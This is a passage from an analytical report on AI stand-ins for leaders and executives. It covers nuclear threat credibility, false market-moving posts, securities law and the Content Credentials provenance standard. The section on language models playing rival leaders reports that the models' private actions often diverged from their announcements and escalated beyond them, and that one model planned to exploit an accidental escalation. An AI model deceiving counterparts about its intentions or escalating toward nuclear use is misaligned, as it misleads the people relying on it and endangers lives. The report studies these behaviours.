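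The surveys did not test a persona that only speaks. Participants in both nuclear versions read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, so they had no reason to wonder whether the threat was his. Putin made the automated threat himself and a machine would have carried it out, whereas people would have to carry out a threat made by a clone. The automated threat was supposed to be more credible because Putin couldn't change his mind, but a president can still change his mind after his clone has threatened someone.

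A leader's AI clone could claim that an automated launch system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, concede that such claims are very hard to verify. A government won't share the source code and has a reason to pretend it has a system it never built. They argue that a claim can work without being fully believed, because a reasonable chance that it is true may make leaders consider backing down. The same uncertainty could instead make a frightened government consider striking first.

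### Language models playing rival leaders

In another experiment, AI systems made both the threats and the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

Each turn went as follows:

1. Both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move.
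2. Each announced what it intended to do.
3. Each privately chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once.

The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at the middle and upper levels of escalation, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall.

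Nuclear pressure usually failed to make an opponent de-escalate. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, from alerts and threats to actual strikes, and opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The simulation also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally coming out one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such accidents. In one game, it chose nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an all-out attack, and its opponent, Gemini, was not told that it was accidental.

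Some players found their accidents useful. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit this. A president might likewise exploit an unwanted threat from his clone by not disowning it while it seemed to be working. Once other governments suspected him of doing this, they would have less reason to believe him when he honestly disowned a threat.

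A clone that is mild in testing may become more aggressive under time pressure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. An official who tests a clone without time pressure won't learn how it responds to someone who insists that only an hour is left.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace these three, which has since happened. The rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, which probably explains some of the nuclear escalation. The models were told that one fictional leader was unpredictable and willing to take risks. No player had to judge whether a threat came from its opponent.

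*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with no reward for escalating. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, crisis scenarios written by experts and asked them to choose a course of action from a list. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. GLM had the highest rate, and nearly all of those answers were threats, which a stand-in could issue without any weapons.

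The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. They shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, a foreign ministry can't confirm a clone's threat by asking the clone again, because a softer second answer may reflect only variation in the model's output.

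Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. If this carries over to clones, a clone's threats may reflect its country's reputation as well as its leader's intentions.

### A real reply and a forged order

In December 2016, Pakistani defence minister Khawaja Mohammad Asif made a nuclear threat against Israel on Twitter in response to a fabricated article. The article claimed that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Israel's defence ministry replied, also on Twitter, that the minister named in the article had never said this.

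Israel knew it had not threatened Pakistan, so it could see that Asif had made a mistake. He also hadn't said what Pakistan would do or when, which left him room to retreat and supports the case for ambiguity. But if Israel's defence minister had used an official clone, the ministry would have needed to search its records before denying the threat. Two clones that answered each other's posts could exchange a dozen threats during that search.

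The fake recording of April 2024 appeared to capture Marcos giving an order to his own forces rather than warning Beijing. An overheard order can be more convincing than a public threat because the speaker doesn't seem to be trying to impress the enemy. Audience costs played little part, because Marcos had promised the public nothing and could deny the order without appearing to back down.

Beijing could also have looked for signs that Philippine forces were carrying out the order, such as ships leaving port or aircraft moving to forward bases. That check was less reliable than usual that week, because the forces might have been moving for the joint exercise with American forces. No Chinese military response to the clip is known.

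### How much a noisy channel matters

Whether a threat is worth believing depends heavily on how often false threats appear on the same channel. Suppose a government thinks, before seeing any message, that there is a 20 percent chance its rival has authorised a threat against it. An authorised threat would have a 90 percent chance of appearing on the rival's usual channel. If the rival has not authorised one, there is still a 30 percent chance that a false threat appears there, because of forgers, misquotations or an improvising clone.

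Now a threat appears. The chance that it is genuine is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43 percent.

In 1,000 such situations, 200 would involve a genuine threat, and 180 of those threats would appear on the channel. The other 800 would produce 240 false threats. More than half the threats the government saw would therefore be false.

On a channel where false threats appear only 1 percent of the time, the same 800 situations would produce 8 false threats. The chance that a threat was genuine would be 180 out of 188, or about 96 percent. The government can rely more on the threats it sees, even though the rival is no more likely to make them than before.

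A digital signature can keep forgers off a channel, but it can't keep out threats that an official clone makes up. If a president connects a clone to an account that used to carry only approved statements, the share of threats on it that he never approved may rise from 1 percent to something closer to 30 percent, even if no one breaks in.

A government that sees a threat on the noisy channel can ask the rival about it over a hotline. Suppose the rival would confirm a genuine threat 90 percent of the time and a false one 1 percent of the time. A confirmation would then raise the chance that the threat is genuine from 43 to about 99 percent, while no confirmation would lower it to about 7 percent. This works only if the two channels fail for separate reasons. If the same clone also drafts the hotline replies, they may add almost no information.

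### A stand-in that outlives its leader

A president at war with a neighbour might have an official AI clone that posts on his account day and night and answers reporters' questions. The clone's server would sign every message automatically.

On Monday the clone threatens to destroy the neighbour's ports. On Tuesday the president gives a public speech and doesn't withdraw the threat. The neighbour can reasonably infer that he accepts it, since he had an easy chance to disown it.

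In a hypothetical case, a missile kills a leader and the aides with him on Wednesday night. Nobody tells the operators of his AI clone, and on Thursday morning it posts a statement condemning the overnight attack and repeating his threat against a neighbouring state. Unlike a handwritten note about the attack, the post doesn't show that anyone survived to write it. The neighbour learns only that the system receives the news and that the signing key still works.

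Rumours of the president's death reach the neighbour, whose intelligence service puts the chance that he is alive at 50 percent. A reporter asks the clone, which says that he is well. It would give that answer whether he was alive or dead, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent. The neighbour also can no longer rely on the lack of a withdrawal as evidence, as it could on Tuesday, because the president may be dead and unable to withdraw a threat. It therefore learns much less from Thursday's threat than from Monday's, though the two look identical.

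On Friday the clone demands that the neighbour withdraw its troops by noon on Saturday or lose its ports. The neighbour watches the country's missile units. If they stay in their barracks, the threat is probably empty. If they move, someone is giving them orders, but satellite pictures won't show who. A general may be following his own plan, or local commanders may have read the posts and assumed they knew what the president wanted. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, the clone can set new terms every hour.

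The neighbour considers withdrawing. Schelling pointed out that a threat of massive destruction works only if it carries an implied promise not to attack an enemy who complies. Nobody has made that promise here, and the generals may strike no matter what the neighbour does. If the neighbour believes this, it gains little by withdrawing and may decide to destroy the missile units first. The clone's threat would then have helped cause a strike that nobody in the president's government wanted.

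The vice-president learns of the death on Friday evening. Switching the clone off may reveal that the president is dead, but if she leaves it on, it will keep making threats she hasn't approved. On Saturday morning she takes office, announces the death and says that nobody authorised anything the account posted after Wednesday night.

By then her public has spent two days reading what seemed to be the president's demands for revenge. Many people will want her to honour them, and backing down may hurt her more than it would have hurt him. The neighbour can see this too, so it may now have good reason to believe a threat that it was right to doubt on Friday.

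The government could have reduced this danger by making the clone's signing key expire every day unless the president renewed it in person. The clone would then have been unable to sign statements by Thursday night. But the neighbour would also have learned from the missing signature that something had happened to the president, and an aide who knew how to renew the key could have kept the clone issuing signed statements.

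## How markets react to false and unconfirmed statements

Traders often have only seconds to check a report, while a government that receives a strange threat can usually take a few hours. Share and oil prices start to change as soon as a few people believe a report, and several false announcements have moved prices a long way before anyone denied them. Trading records show what happened almost minute by minute, so these cases are better documented than most diplomatic ones.

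### Explosions, bitcoin and a tariff pause

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers using the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) falsely reported two explosions at the White House and said that Barack Obama was injured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 150 points, or about 1 percent. KQED (2013) relayed a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 share index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Associated Press (2013) reported that by about 1:13, shares, bonds and oil were trading roughly where they had been before the tweet.

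The AP also runs a news wire for paying subscribers, and DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false report never appeared there. If the AP had really learned of explosions at the White House, it would have reported them on its wire. Many trading firms subscribe to such wires and could have checked within seconds, but the first sellers evidently didn't wait that long.

On 9 January 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lost control of its account on X. Investors expected the agency to approve the first funds that would hold bitcoin and trade like ordinary shares. At 4:11 pm, the account falsely announced the approval. The chairman, Gary Gensler, denied it from his own account at 4:26, and staff posted a correction on the hijacked account at 4:42, according to the SEC's timeline (2024). Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to around $45,200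 after the denial, Daily Sabah reported.

For 16 minutes, posts on the SEC's account and its chairman's account contradicted each other, and either account could have been the hijacked one. Under the SEC's own rule, it announces decisions on its website and its posts only repeat them, so the website would have settled the matter. But according to The Standard's *Compromised SEC account raises fresh questions about X security*, news organisations including Bloomberg were watching the X account for the announcement.

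Someone took over the SEC's X account without needing AI. They got a phone company to move the number linked to the account to another device, then reset the password. Six months earlier, after staff had trouble logging in, the SEC had asked X to turn off the account's second login check, and it had not turned it back on. An Alabama man later went to prison for his part in the attack, which included using a fake identity card at a phone shop.

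In the third case nobody hijacked anything. Share prices had been falling since Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025. On the morning of 7 April, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered, "I think the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide." Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced what followed:

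- 10:09: Share prices start to climb.
- 10:11: An X account with nearly 700 followers posts that, according to Hassett, Trump is considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.
- 10:13: An account called Walter Bloomberg, which has 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posts the same claim. The television channel CNBC repeats it soon afterwards, and Reuters publishes a story based on CNBC's headline.
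- 10:33: CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls the claim "fake news".
- 10:38: A White House account on X denies it too.

The S&P 500 rose more than 7 percent and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025). Jones (2025) estimated that the swing added and then erased $2.4 trillion in value.

Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China, and the S&P 500 rose about 9.5 percent that day. Someone who had bought at the top of the false rally and held until then would have made a profit. The SEC also approved the bitcoin funds the day after the hacker's announcement, which Financial Advisor described as coming 24 hours before the agency was ready.

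A sceptical trader who asked only whether these two announcements sounded plausible would have believed both. The trader would have been right about the policy, but also needed to know whether anyone had decided on it yet. The White House's denial didn't entirely settle that. "Fake news" could mean that Hassett had never made the statement, which was true, or that Trump wasn't considering a pause, which outsiders couldn't check.

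### The tanker that nobody escorted

The best-documented case from 2026 involves a false post from a genuine account. On 10 March, while the Iran war was keeping most ships out of the Strait of Hormuz, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through it. Al Jazeera's *White House denies US military escorted tanker in Hormuz after deleted post* reported that the post went up at about 1:02 pm Washington time and was gone within about half an hour. The Independent, citing The Wall Street Journal, said it stayed up for roughly ten minutes. No escort had taken place, and the department said its staff had put the wrong caption on a video.

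Roytburg (2026) reports in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* that US crude fell by as much as 19 percent. Wright's post can't account for all of that. The figure presumably measures the drop from Monday's settlement price of about $95 a barrel to the day's low of about $77, and crude had already dropped below $90 after Trump told CBS that the war was "very complete, pretty much". Oil also stayed low after the correction and settled 12 percent down on the day. The post may have caused a fall of around a tenth, which is still a very large effect for one sentence. The article's other figure, $84 million lost in ten minutes, covers a single oil fund and is a poor measure of the market as a whole.

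Traders who had followed the morning's news had good reason to doubt the post. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said earlier that day that the military was only starting to assess whether escorts were feasible, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). After the post, a Fox News correspondent citing military sources denied the escort, as did Iran's Fars news agency, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*. Since both sides in the war denied it, the escort very probably didn't happen. The White House took longer to deny it publicly, and Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) is timed just after 3 pm, about two hours after the post.

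A minister's conversational clone could cause the kind of error Wright made. Someone else wrote the post that appeared on his account, and he evidently hadn't checked it. Two days later he took "full ownership" and promised to review the department's posts personally, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes 'Full Ownership' for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026). A minister can review a few posts a day but couldn't keep up with a clone that holds a thousand conversations.

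Forgers also imitate leaders' posts. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post A Truth Social Message* (2026) debunked a screenshot from October in which Trump appeared to scold Ukraine's president for attacking refineries. A forgery like that could move oil prices if traders believed it, since Trump's real posts do. On 23 March he announced a five-day pause in strikes on Iranian energy sites, and crude fell $7.60 in two minutes, according to S&P Global (2026). Iran denied that any talks had taken place. Traders could have checked the account to confirm that Trump wrote the post, but they would still have had to guess whether there was a deal.

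### Why it pays to trade on a rumour

Traders who act on unconfirmed reports aren't necessarily being careless. Suppose a report appears that would push a share price up. A trader who buys at once gains 3 percent if the report is true and loses 1 percent if it is false. If the chance that it is true is *p*, the average result in percent is

3*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

Traders can expect to profit from buying on a report they think is probably false. If buying would gain 3 percent when the report is true and lose 1 percent when it is false, the expected return is positive whenever the chance that it is true is more than one in four. At a 40 percent chance, a trader expects to make 0.6 percent. More generally, acting on a report has a positive expected return when the chance that it is true exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

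The bitcoin case had worse odds. A buyer at $46,730 was 2.7 percent ahead at the peak and 3.3 percent behind after the denial. If those were the stakes, buying made sense only if the news had more than a 55 percent chance of being true. Most people would have put the chance far higher, because the news came from the regulator's verified account and concerned a decision expected that week, so buying was a reasonable bet even though the buyers lost money.

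Traders have to buy quickly to get the 3 percent gain, because once enough people have bought, the price already reflects the news and latecomers gain nothing. Trading firms therefore have computers read headlines and place orders before a person could finish reading them. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites The Wall Street Journal's finding that high-frequency trading drove the tariff episode.

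Other people's trades can also look like confirmation. The operators of the Walter Bloomberg account decided that the tariff headline must be credible "given the market movement", Czopek reports. But prices were moving because other traders had seen the same headline. CNBC then tried to explain the rally by citing the claim, and Reuters cited CNBC. By 10:30 a careful investor could have found four apparent confirmations of the report (an X account with a large following, a television channel, a news agency and a soaring index), but all four probably came from one headline whose author nobody has identified.

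### What would make traders wait

Faster confirmation discourages trading on unconfirmed reports if traders who wait can still profit. Suppose that buying at once gains 3 percent if a report is true and loses 1 percent if it is false, while waiting for officials to confirm it gains 2 percent if it is true and loses nothing if it is false. If *p* is the chance that the report is true, the expected return is 4*p* − 1 percent from buying at once and 2*p* percent from waiting, so the trader should buy early only if *p* is above one half. If confirmation comes too late for the trader to gain anything by waiting, the threshold falls to one in four.

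Faster denials alone can encourage traders to act on rumours instead of waiting. If a ministry denies false reports so quickly that an early buyer loses only 0.5 percent, buying is profitable on average whenever a rumour has more than a one in seven chance of being true, so traders will act on less reliable rumours than before. A press office that wants them to wait has to confirm true reports as quickly as it denies false ones.

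Trading halts give everyone time to check a statement. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below its previous close. That rule would not have helped in 2013, when the index fell about 1 percent, or in 2025, when it rose, because the rule covers only falls. Bitcoin trades around the clock on many exchanges with no common halt. Halts work better for a single company. When Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted in August 2018 that he was considering buying out the company's shareholders and had "funding secured", the Nasdaq exchange stopped trading in Tesla for more than an hour and a half, until the company had published a fuller statement. An exchange can demand an explanation from a company it lists, but not from a president. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts.

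A single official feed would make rumours easier to dismiss, since a decision that wasn't on it would probably not have been made. If the US government had announced tariff changes in only one place, traders would have had less reason to believe the 7 April headline, which was only a claim about an interview. But traders would also trust the feed more, so a false message on it would do more damage. The SEC's account was close to such a feed for people waiting for its decision on bitcoin, which is why the hijacker wanted it.

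Trump's account on Truth Social already serves as a feed of this kind. In August 2026 the platform's parent company, in which Trump is the largest shareholder, began charging up to $100,000 a month for a faster version. NPR's *Trump sued over service selling faster access to Truth Social posts* (2026) reported more than ten customers, mainly high-frequency trading firms. The advantage is a split second, according to Axios' *Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall* (2026). That is too short to confirm a post with the White House, so customers who trade within it can check only that the post is on the account.

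Traders learn to discount a source that keeps disappointing them. Davis and Geman (2026), in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*, tracked 269 of Trump's posts about Iran or the Strait of Hormuz between 28 February and 19 August. Oil prices moved by 0.73 percent on average after a post, compared with 0.2 percent between ordinary five-minute periods, and the effect shrank as the war went on. The 0.73 percent figure is probably too high, because for posts made while the market was closed, they compared prices just before the previous close with prices just after the next opening, which also captures whatever else happened overnight. The decline is easier to believe. An analyst told them that many of the president's statements had "zero correlation" with how many barrels were leaving the strait. By contrast, the author of the Hormuz threat issued in Mojtaba Khamenei's name was in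 doubt, but ships were already under attack.

### Executives who send an avatar

Companies already use AI stand-ins for statements that investors trade on. In May 2025 an avatar of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, presented its quarterly results in a short video. Days later an avatar of Eric Yuan, who runs the video-call company Zoom, gave the opening remarks on its results call, and Yuan took analysts' questions himself. Both avatars were scripted and introduced themselves as AI. Yuan's arrangement is sensible because lawyers had presumably approved the opening remarks, while nobody could approve his answers beforehand.

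The Straits Times reports that the marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, "presented" to his board through a video of his avatar when he could not attend a meeting.

Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, used Anthropic's model Claude to build a clone of himself that employees can consult before they bring something to him. Circle's shares have traded in New York since June 2025, so what he seems to say about the business can be worth money. An employee might ask the clone how the quarter is going and get a confident answer that is either based on internal messages or made up.

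### What American securities law asks of a clone

*Regulation FD* (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars a listed company from giving important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, before the public gets it. A company that deliberately discloses such information must publish it at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, it must publish promptly once a senior official finds out, and no later than 24 hours afterward or the start of the next trading day in New York, whichever is later. Most conversations with employees fall outside the rule because employees owe the company confidentiality, so Allaire's clone is fairly unlikely to break it while talking only to staff. Klarna, which listed in New York in September 2025, is exempt from Regulation FD as a foreign company.

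A company would run into trouble if it opened its clone to analysts or shareholders. Suppose the clone tells one analyst, correctly, that sales will beat the forecast, and the company hasn't published this. Under the rule, a disclosure is deliberate if the person making it knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was important and unpublished. That test is hard to apply to a language model, so a court would more likely ask whether executives were reckless to train it on internal figures and then let analysts question it. If the leak counts as accidental, the time limit starts only when a senior official learns of it. With thousands of private chats, officials might never find out unless someone reads the records.

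In an April 2013 report, the SEC explained how the rule applies to social media. In July 2012, Reed Hastings, chief executive of Netflix, had written on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month for the first time. Netflix had not announced this anywhere else. Its shares rose from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day, although they had already been rising that morning. The SEC took no action against him. It said that companies may announce news on social media if they have told investors beforehand which channels to watch, and that an executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify without such notice. By the same reasoning, a company could presumably name its chief executive's avatar as an official channel. That works if the avatar posts videos to everyone, but not if it is a clone that gives each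 person a different private answer, because even with notice those answers wouldn't reach the public.

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, applies to a person who makes an untrue statement about something that matters to investors, either intending to deceive or, in most courts, acting recklessly. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. The justices compared this to a speech, which belongs to the speaker even if someone else drafted it. This rule is easy to apply to a scripted avatar. It is harder to apply to a clone, because the company controls whether the clone speaks but no person controls each sentence. A judge could still treat the company as the maker, since there is no better candidate.

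Proving the state of mind would be harder. The tribunal in the Air Canada case needed only carelessness to find the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares, but an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 has to show at least recklessness. Perhaps nobody was reckless if a clone invents a profit figure on its first day, but the investor has a much better argument if the clone has invented three and the company leaves it running. A 1995 law protects companies from private lawsuits over honest forecasts that carry suitable warnings, and a company could lose that protection if its clone leaves the warning out.

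Musk's tweet shows how the rules apply to a human executive. Tesla had told investors in 2013 to follow his account, so it was an official channel. The SEC said the funding was far from secured and sued him for fraud. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing, and a jury later cleared him in a separate suit by investors. As part of the settlement, Tesla agreed to oversee his posts about the company and approve them before publication. Wright also promised prior approval after the tanker post, but a conversational clone's replies can't be approved in advance.

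### Governments have no filing system

American companies file their official announcements in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. They must report many important events within four business days, and anyone who doubts a chief executive's video can compare it with the filing. A filing isn't proof, however, because it can also be fake. In May 2015 someone used EDGAR to file a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon, and Avon's shares jumped by as much as 20 percent before the company said it had received no such offer. Still, investors know where to check a statement, and the company has to answer for what its officers file.

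Statistics offices publish employment and inflation figures at times announced months ahead, central banks do much the same with interest rates, and the SEC posts its own decisions on its website first. No equivalent system covers a president's or minister's announcements about war, tariffs or shipping. In the US, many orders eventually appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the market has moved long before then. In their *Complaint* (2026) against Trump over the faster feed, The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation say that he "frequently—and exclusively" posts official announcements on Truth Social, including those about attacks and ceasefires. If so, someone who suspects the account has been hijacked has no second official text to compare with the post.

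The two systems also differ on early access to announcements. A listed company that sold early access to its chief executive's market-moving announcements would break Regulation FD. The regulation doesn't bind presidents, so the plaintiffs have had to argue that the service is unconstitutional. Investors also have no obvious claim against a minister whose post costs them money, and Wright took "full ownership" without having to pay anyone.

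Governments could copy the Netflix rule with little effort. A ministry would publish a list of the channels on which it announces decisions, say whether any AI stand-in is among them, and put the same text on its own website before or together with every post. Signed releases would make copies of that text easier to check. A hijacker would then have to take over two systems at once, and traders' software could look for the second copy in less than a second, about as long as traders are willing to wait. The rule would not prevent staff errors like the wrong caption from Wright's staff, who could have published it in both places.

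## Content Credentials: what a signed media file proves

A ministry can sign a press release with an ordinary digital signature because every faithful copy has the same words. Video is harder to sign because newsrooms trim it and websites compress it. Each change produces a different hash, so an ordinary signature would fail on most of the copies people watch.

Content Credentials, the best-known attempt to solve this problem, are signed records of how a file was made and what has happened to it since. They are usually stored inside the file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined.

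### From the camera to the checking software

Suppose a ministry films a speech with a camera that supports the standard. Under C2PA's specification, the camera's software would do roughly this:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are single statements about the file, such as the time and the fact that a camera captured it.
2. It computes a hash of the pictures and sound and stores this as another assertion, which ties the record to this one video. The calculation skips the part of the file where the record will sit, because a record can't contain a hash of itself.
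3. It lists all the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with its secret key and attaches a *certificate*, in which an outside authority vouches for the owner of the matching public key.
5. It sends the signature to a time-stamping service, which signs it again together with the current time.

If a forger changes one frame, the video no longer matches the hash from step 2. If he updates that hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim. If he updates the claim as well, the signature fails verification.

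A viewer can upload the file to a free checking site. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results. "Valid" means the file and its record are intact, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list of recognised signers. "No Content Credentials found" means the file never had any or has lost them. Time-stamping services are on a separate list from signers (C2PA, 2025).

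C2PA attributes to the signer only what the signing product did or recorded itself. If a press officer types in the caption "Address by the foreign minister", the caption belongs on a list of *gathered* assertions, which are not attributed to the signer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* sums up a gathered assertion as "This was already present; I preserved it." The signature protects the caption from later changes even if the caption was false from the start.

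The time stamp is also easy to mistake for the recording date. It shows only that the signature existed by a certain moment. If Iran's Mehr agency had signed its old clip of Mojtaba Khamenei in August 2026, the stamp would correctly have given an August date for a recording from before the war. If the camera had signed the clip during filming, the stamp would have given a date close to when it was recorded.

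### How edits are chained

When someone trims the recording of the speech, the original hash no longer matches the file. An editing program that supports the standard therefore adds and signs a new record, which lists the trim and contains a new hash. The camera's record stays in the file as part of its history. A video assembled from several clips can carry a record for each clip.

Viewers of an edited video can't check the camera's record against the original, because the edited file no longer contains it. The editing program has to make that check when it opens the file and then record the result. Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, point out that the standard therefore relies on the editor being trustworthy. A later program can delete an earlier assertion, for example one that would identify a photographer in danger, but it has to list the deletion.

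A forger can take advantage of this without breaking any cryptography. He makes a fake speech with a tool that adds no credentials, opens it in a reputable editing program and exports it. The program signs the export and is a recognised signer, so checking software could report "Trusted". The history would correctly begin with a file of unknown origin, but a viewer who read only the word "Trusted" would miss that.

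### Declaring that AI made it

Content Credentials label AI use mainly through a field called the *digital source type*. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes one value for files generated entirely by a model, another for existing material altered by AI, and a third for files that combine several elements, at least one of them synthetic. The label can also apply to part of a file. C2PA's example marks one speaker's face as an AI replacement between 32.5 and 47 seconds, inside a rectangle on the screen. A government that dubs its president into another language could use this to mark only the sound as synthetic.

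A newer *AI disclosure* assertion names the model and has an optional field for human oversight. Google's code for handling these records lists three values for that field: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. An honest ministry could use them to tell viewers whether they are watching a scripted avatar or a conversational clone, a distinction a deepfake detector can't make. It could also attach the avatar's script to the file as a recorded input, so viewers could compare the approved text with what the avatar says.

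Content Credentials depend on the maker's honesty. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that software reading the credentials extracts what the maker put there and checks that nobody has altered it since, but does not test for AI.

### Naming the ministry

Since version 2.0 of the standard, the signer has been a product, such as a camera or an editing program, so its signature does not identify the ministry. For people and organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to a separate *identity assertion*, designed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The ministry obtains a certificate and uses its own key to sign a list of assertions in the record, including the one that holds the video's hash. The finished file then has one signature from the tool and another from the ministry.

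CAWG's *Identity Assertion* recommends reading the ministry's signature to mean that it authorised the file or took an active part in making it. The signature alone therefore doesn't prove authorisation, because a press office takes an active part in making every video it edits, including those it decides not to release.

Viewers also need a reason to trust the ministry's certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, and software that checks credentials under CAWG's rules must support that list. A foreign ministry isn't a news publisher, so it would need a comparable list of government offices.

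A minister who wanted to sign personally could use a service that collects evidence of someone's identity and vouches for it. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the technology, warns in *Using the CAWG identity assertion* that a valid signature from such a service shows only who controls an identifier. Anyone can create an identifier, so the group's software treats these services as untrusted unless they are on an approved list.

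### Three releases from one ministry

Suppose a foreign ministry releases a filmed speech, a video of its scripted avatar and a spoken reply from the minister's clone. It uses recognised products, fills in every optional field honestly and adds its identity signature to all three. A viewer's software could report the following:

| | Filmed speech | Scripted avatar | Clone's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
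| Tool that signed | Camera, then editing program | Avatar software | Clone's server |
| Source | Camera, with human edits | AI model | AI model |
| Human oversight | Not applicable | Human-validated | Fully autonomous |
| Organisation | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry |
| Overall result | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Did the minister decide to say this? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

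The filmed speech is the best evidence of what the minister physically said. But an outtake of him reading a draft the cabinet had rejected would produce the same column. A valid signature shows that someone used the ministry's key, but it doesn't show that the minister decided anything.

The avatar's video is entirely synthetic, but it may be the most official of the three if the minister has to approve every script before the avatar delivers it. The term "human-validated" suggests such a rule but doesn't specify who checked the video or what they checked for, so it might apply even if an intern only listened for mispronounced names.

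The clone's server signs each reply automatically, so the reply carries the ministry's name even though nobody there has read it. The ministry could avoid this by getting the clone a separate certificate under a name such as "Foreign Ministry automated assistant" and keeping its main key off the server.

In *On-Device Watermarking*, Kherraz (2025) objects that someone who distrusts a government will also distrust the pictures it signs. He calls the standard, by itself, only a minor improvement on checking which website hosts a file. This objection is weaker for official statements, because an ambassador often needs to know only whether a government issued a video. For that, he can rely on the signature even of a ministry he considers dishonest. He can also check a file that reached him through a chat group, if it still contains the signed record.

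### Where the record goes missing

Platforms often don't tell viewers that a video is AI-made, even when the file carries Content Credentials. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to click on the description to see the notice. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had labelled only about 30 percent of 516 AI-made test posts.

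IPTC reported in July 2026 that LinkedIn displays credentials on images and videos and that TikTok labels uploads when their credentials indicate AI use. But TikTok's label alone would mark the ministry's avatar as AI-generated without showing viewers that the ministry had signed it.

Publishers lose records too. IPTC warns that systems for managing and delivering web pages often strip the records unless someone configures them not to. A website that makes several sizes of each picture must also sign each one. A screenshot does not keep the record.

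There is little agreement about what viewers should conclude when a file has no Content Credentials. In its deployment guidance, C2PA tells viewers to treat such files cautiously. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" to whether viewers should distrust them, then says that nobody should judge a file purely on whether it has credentials. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be enough to suggest that a file might not be trustworthy. World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that their absence can already lower trust.

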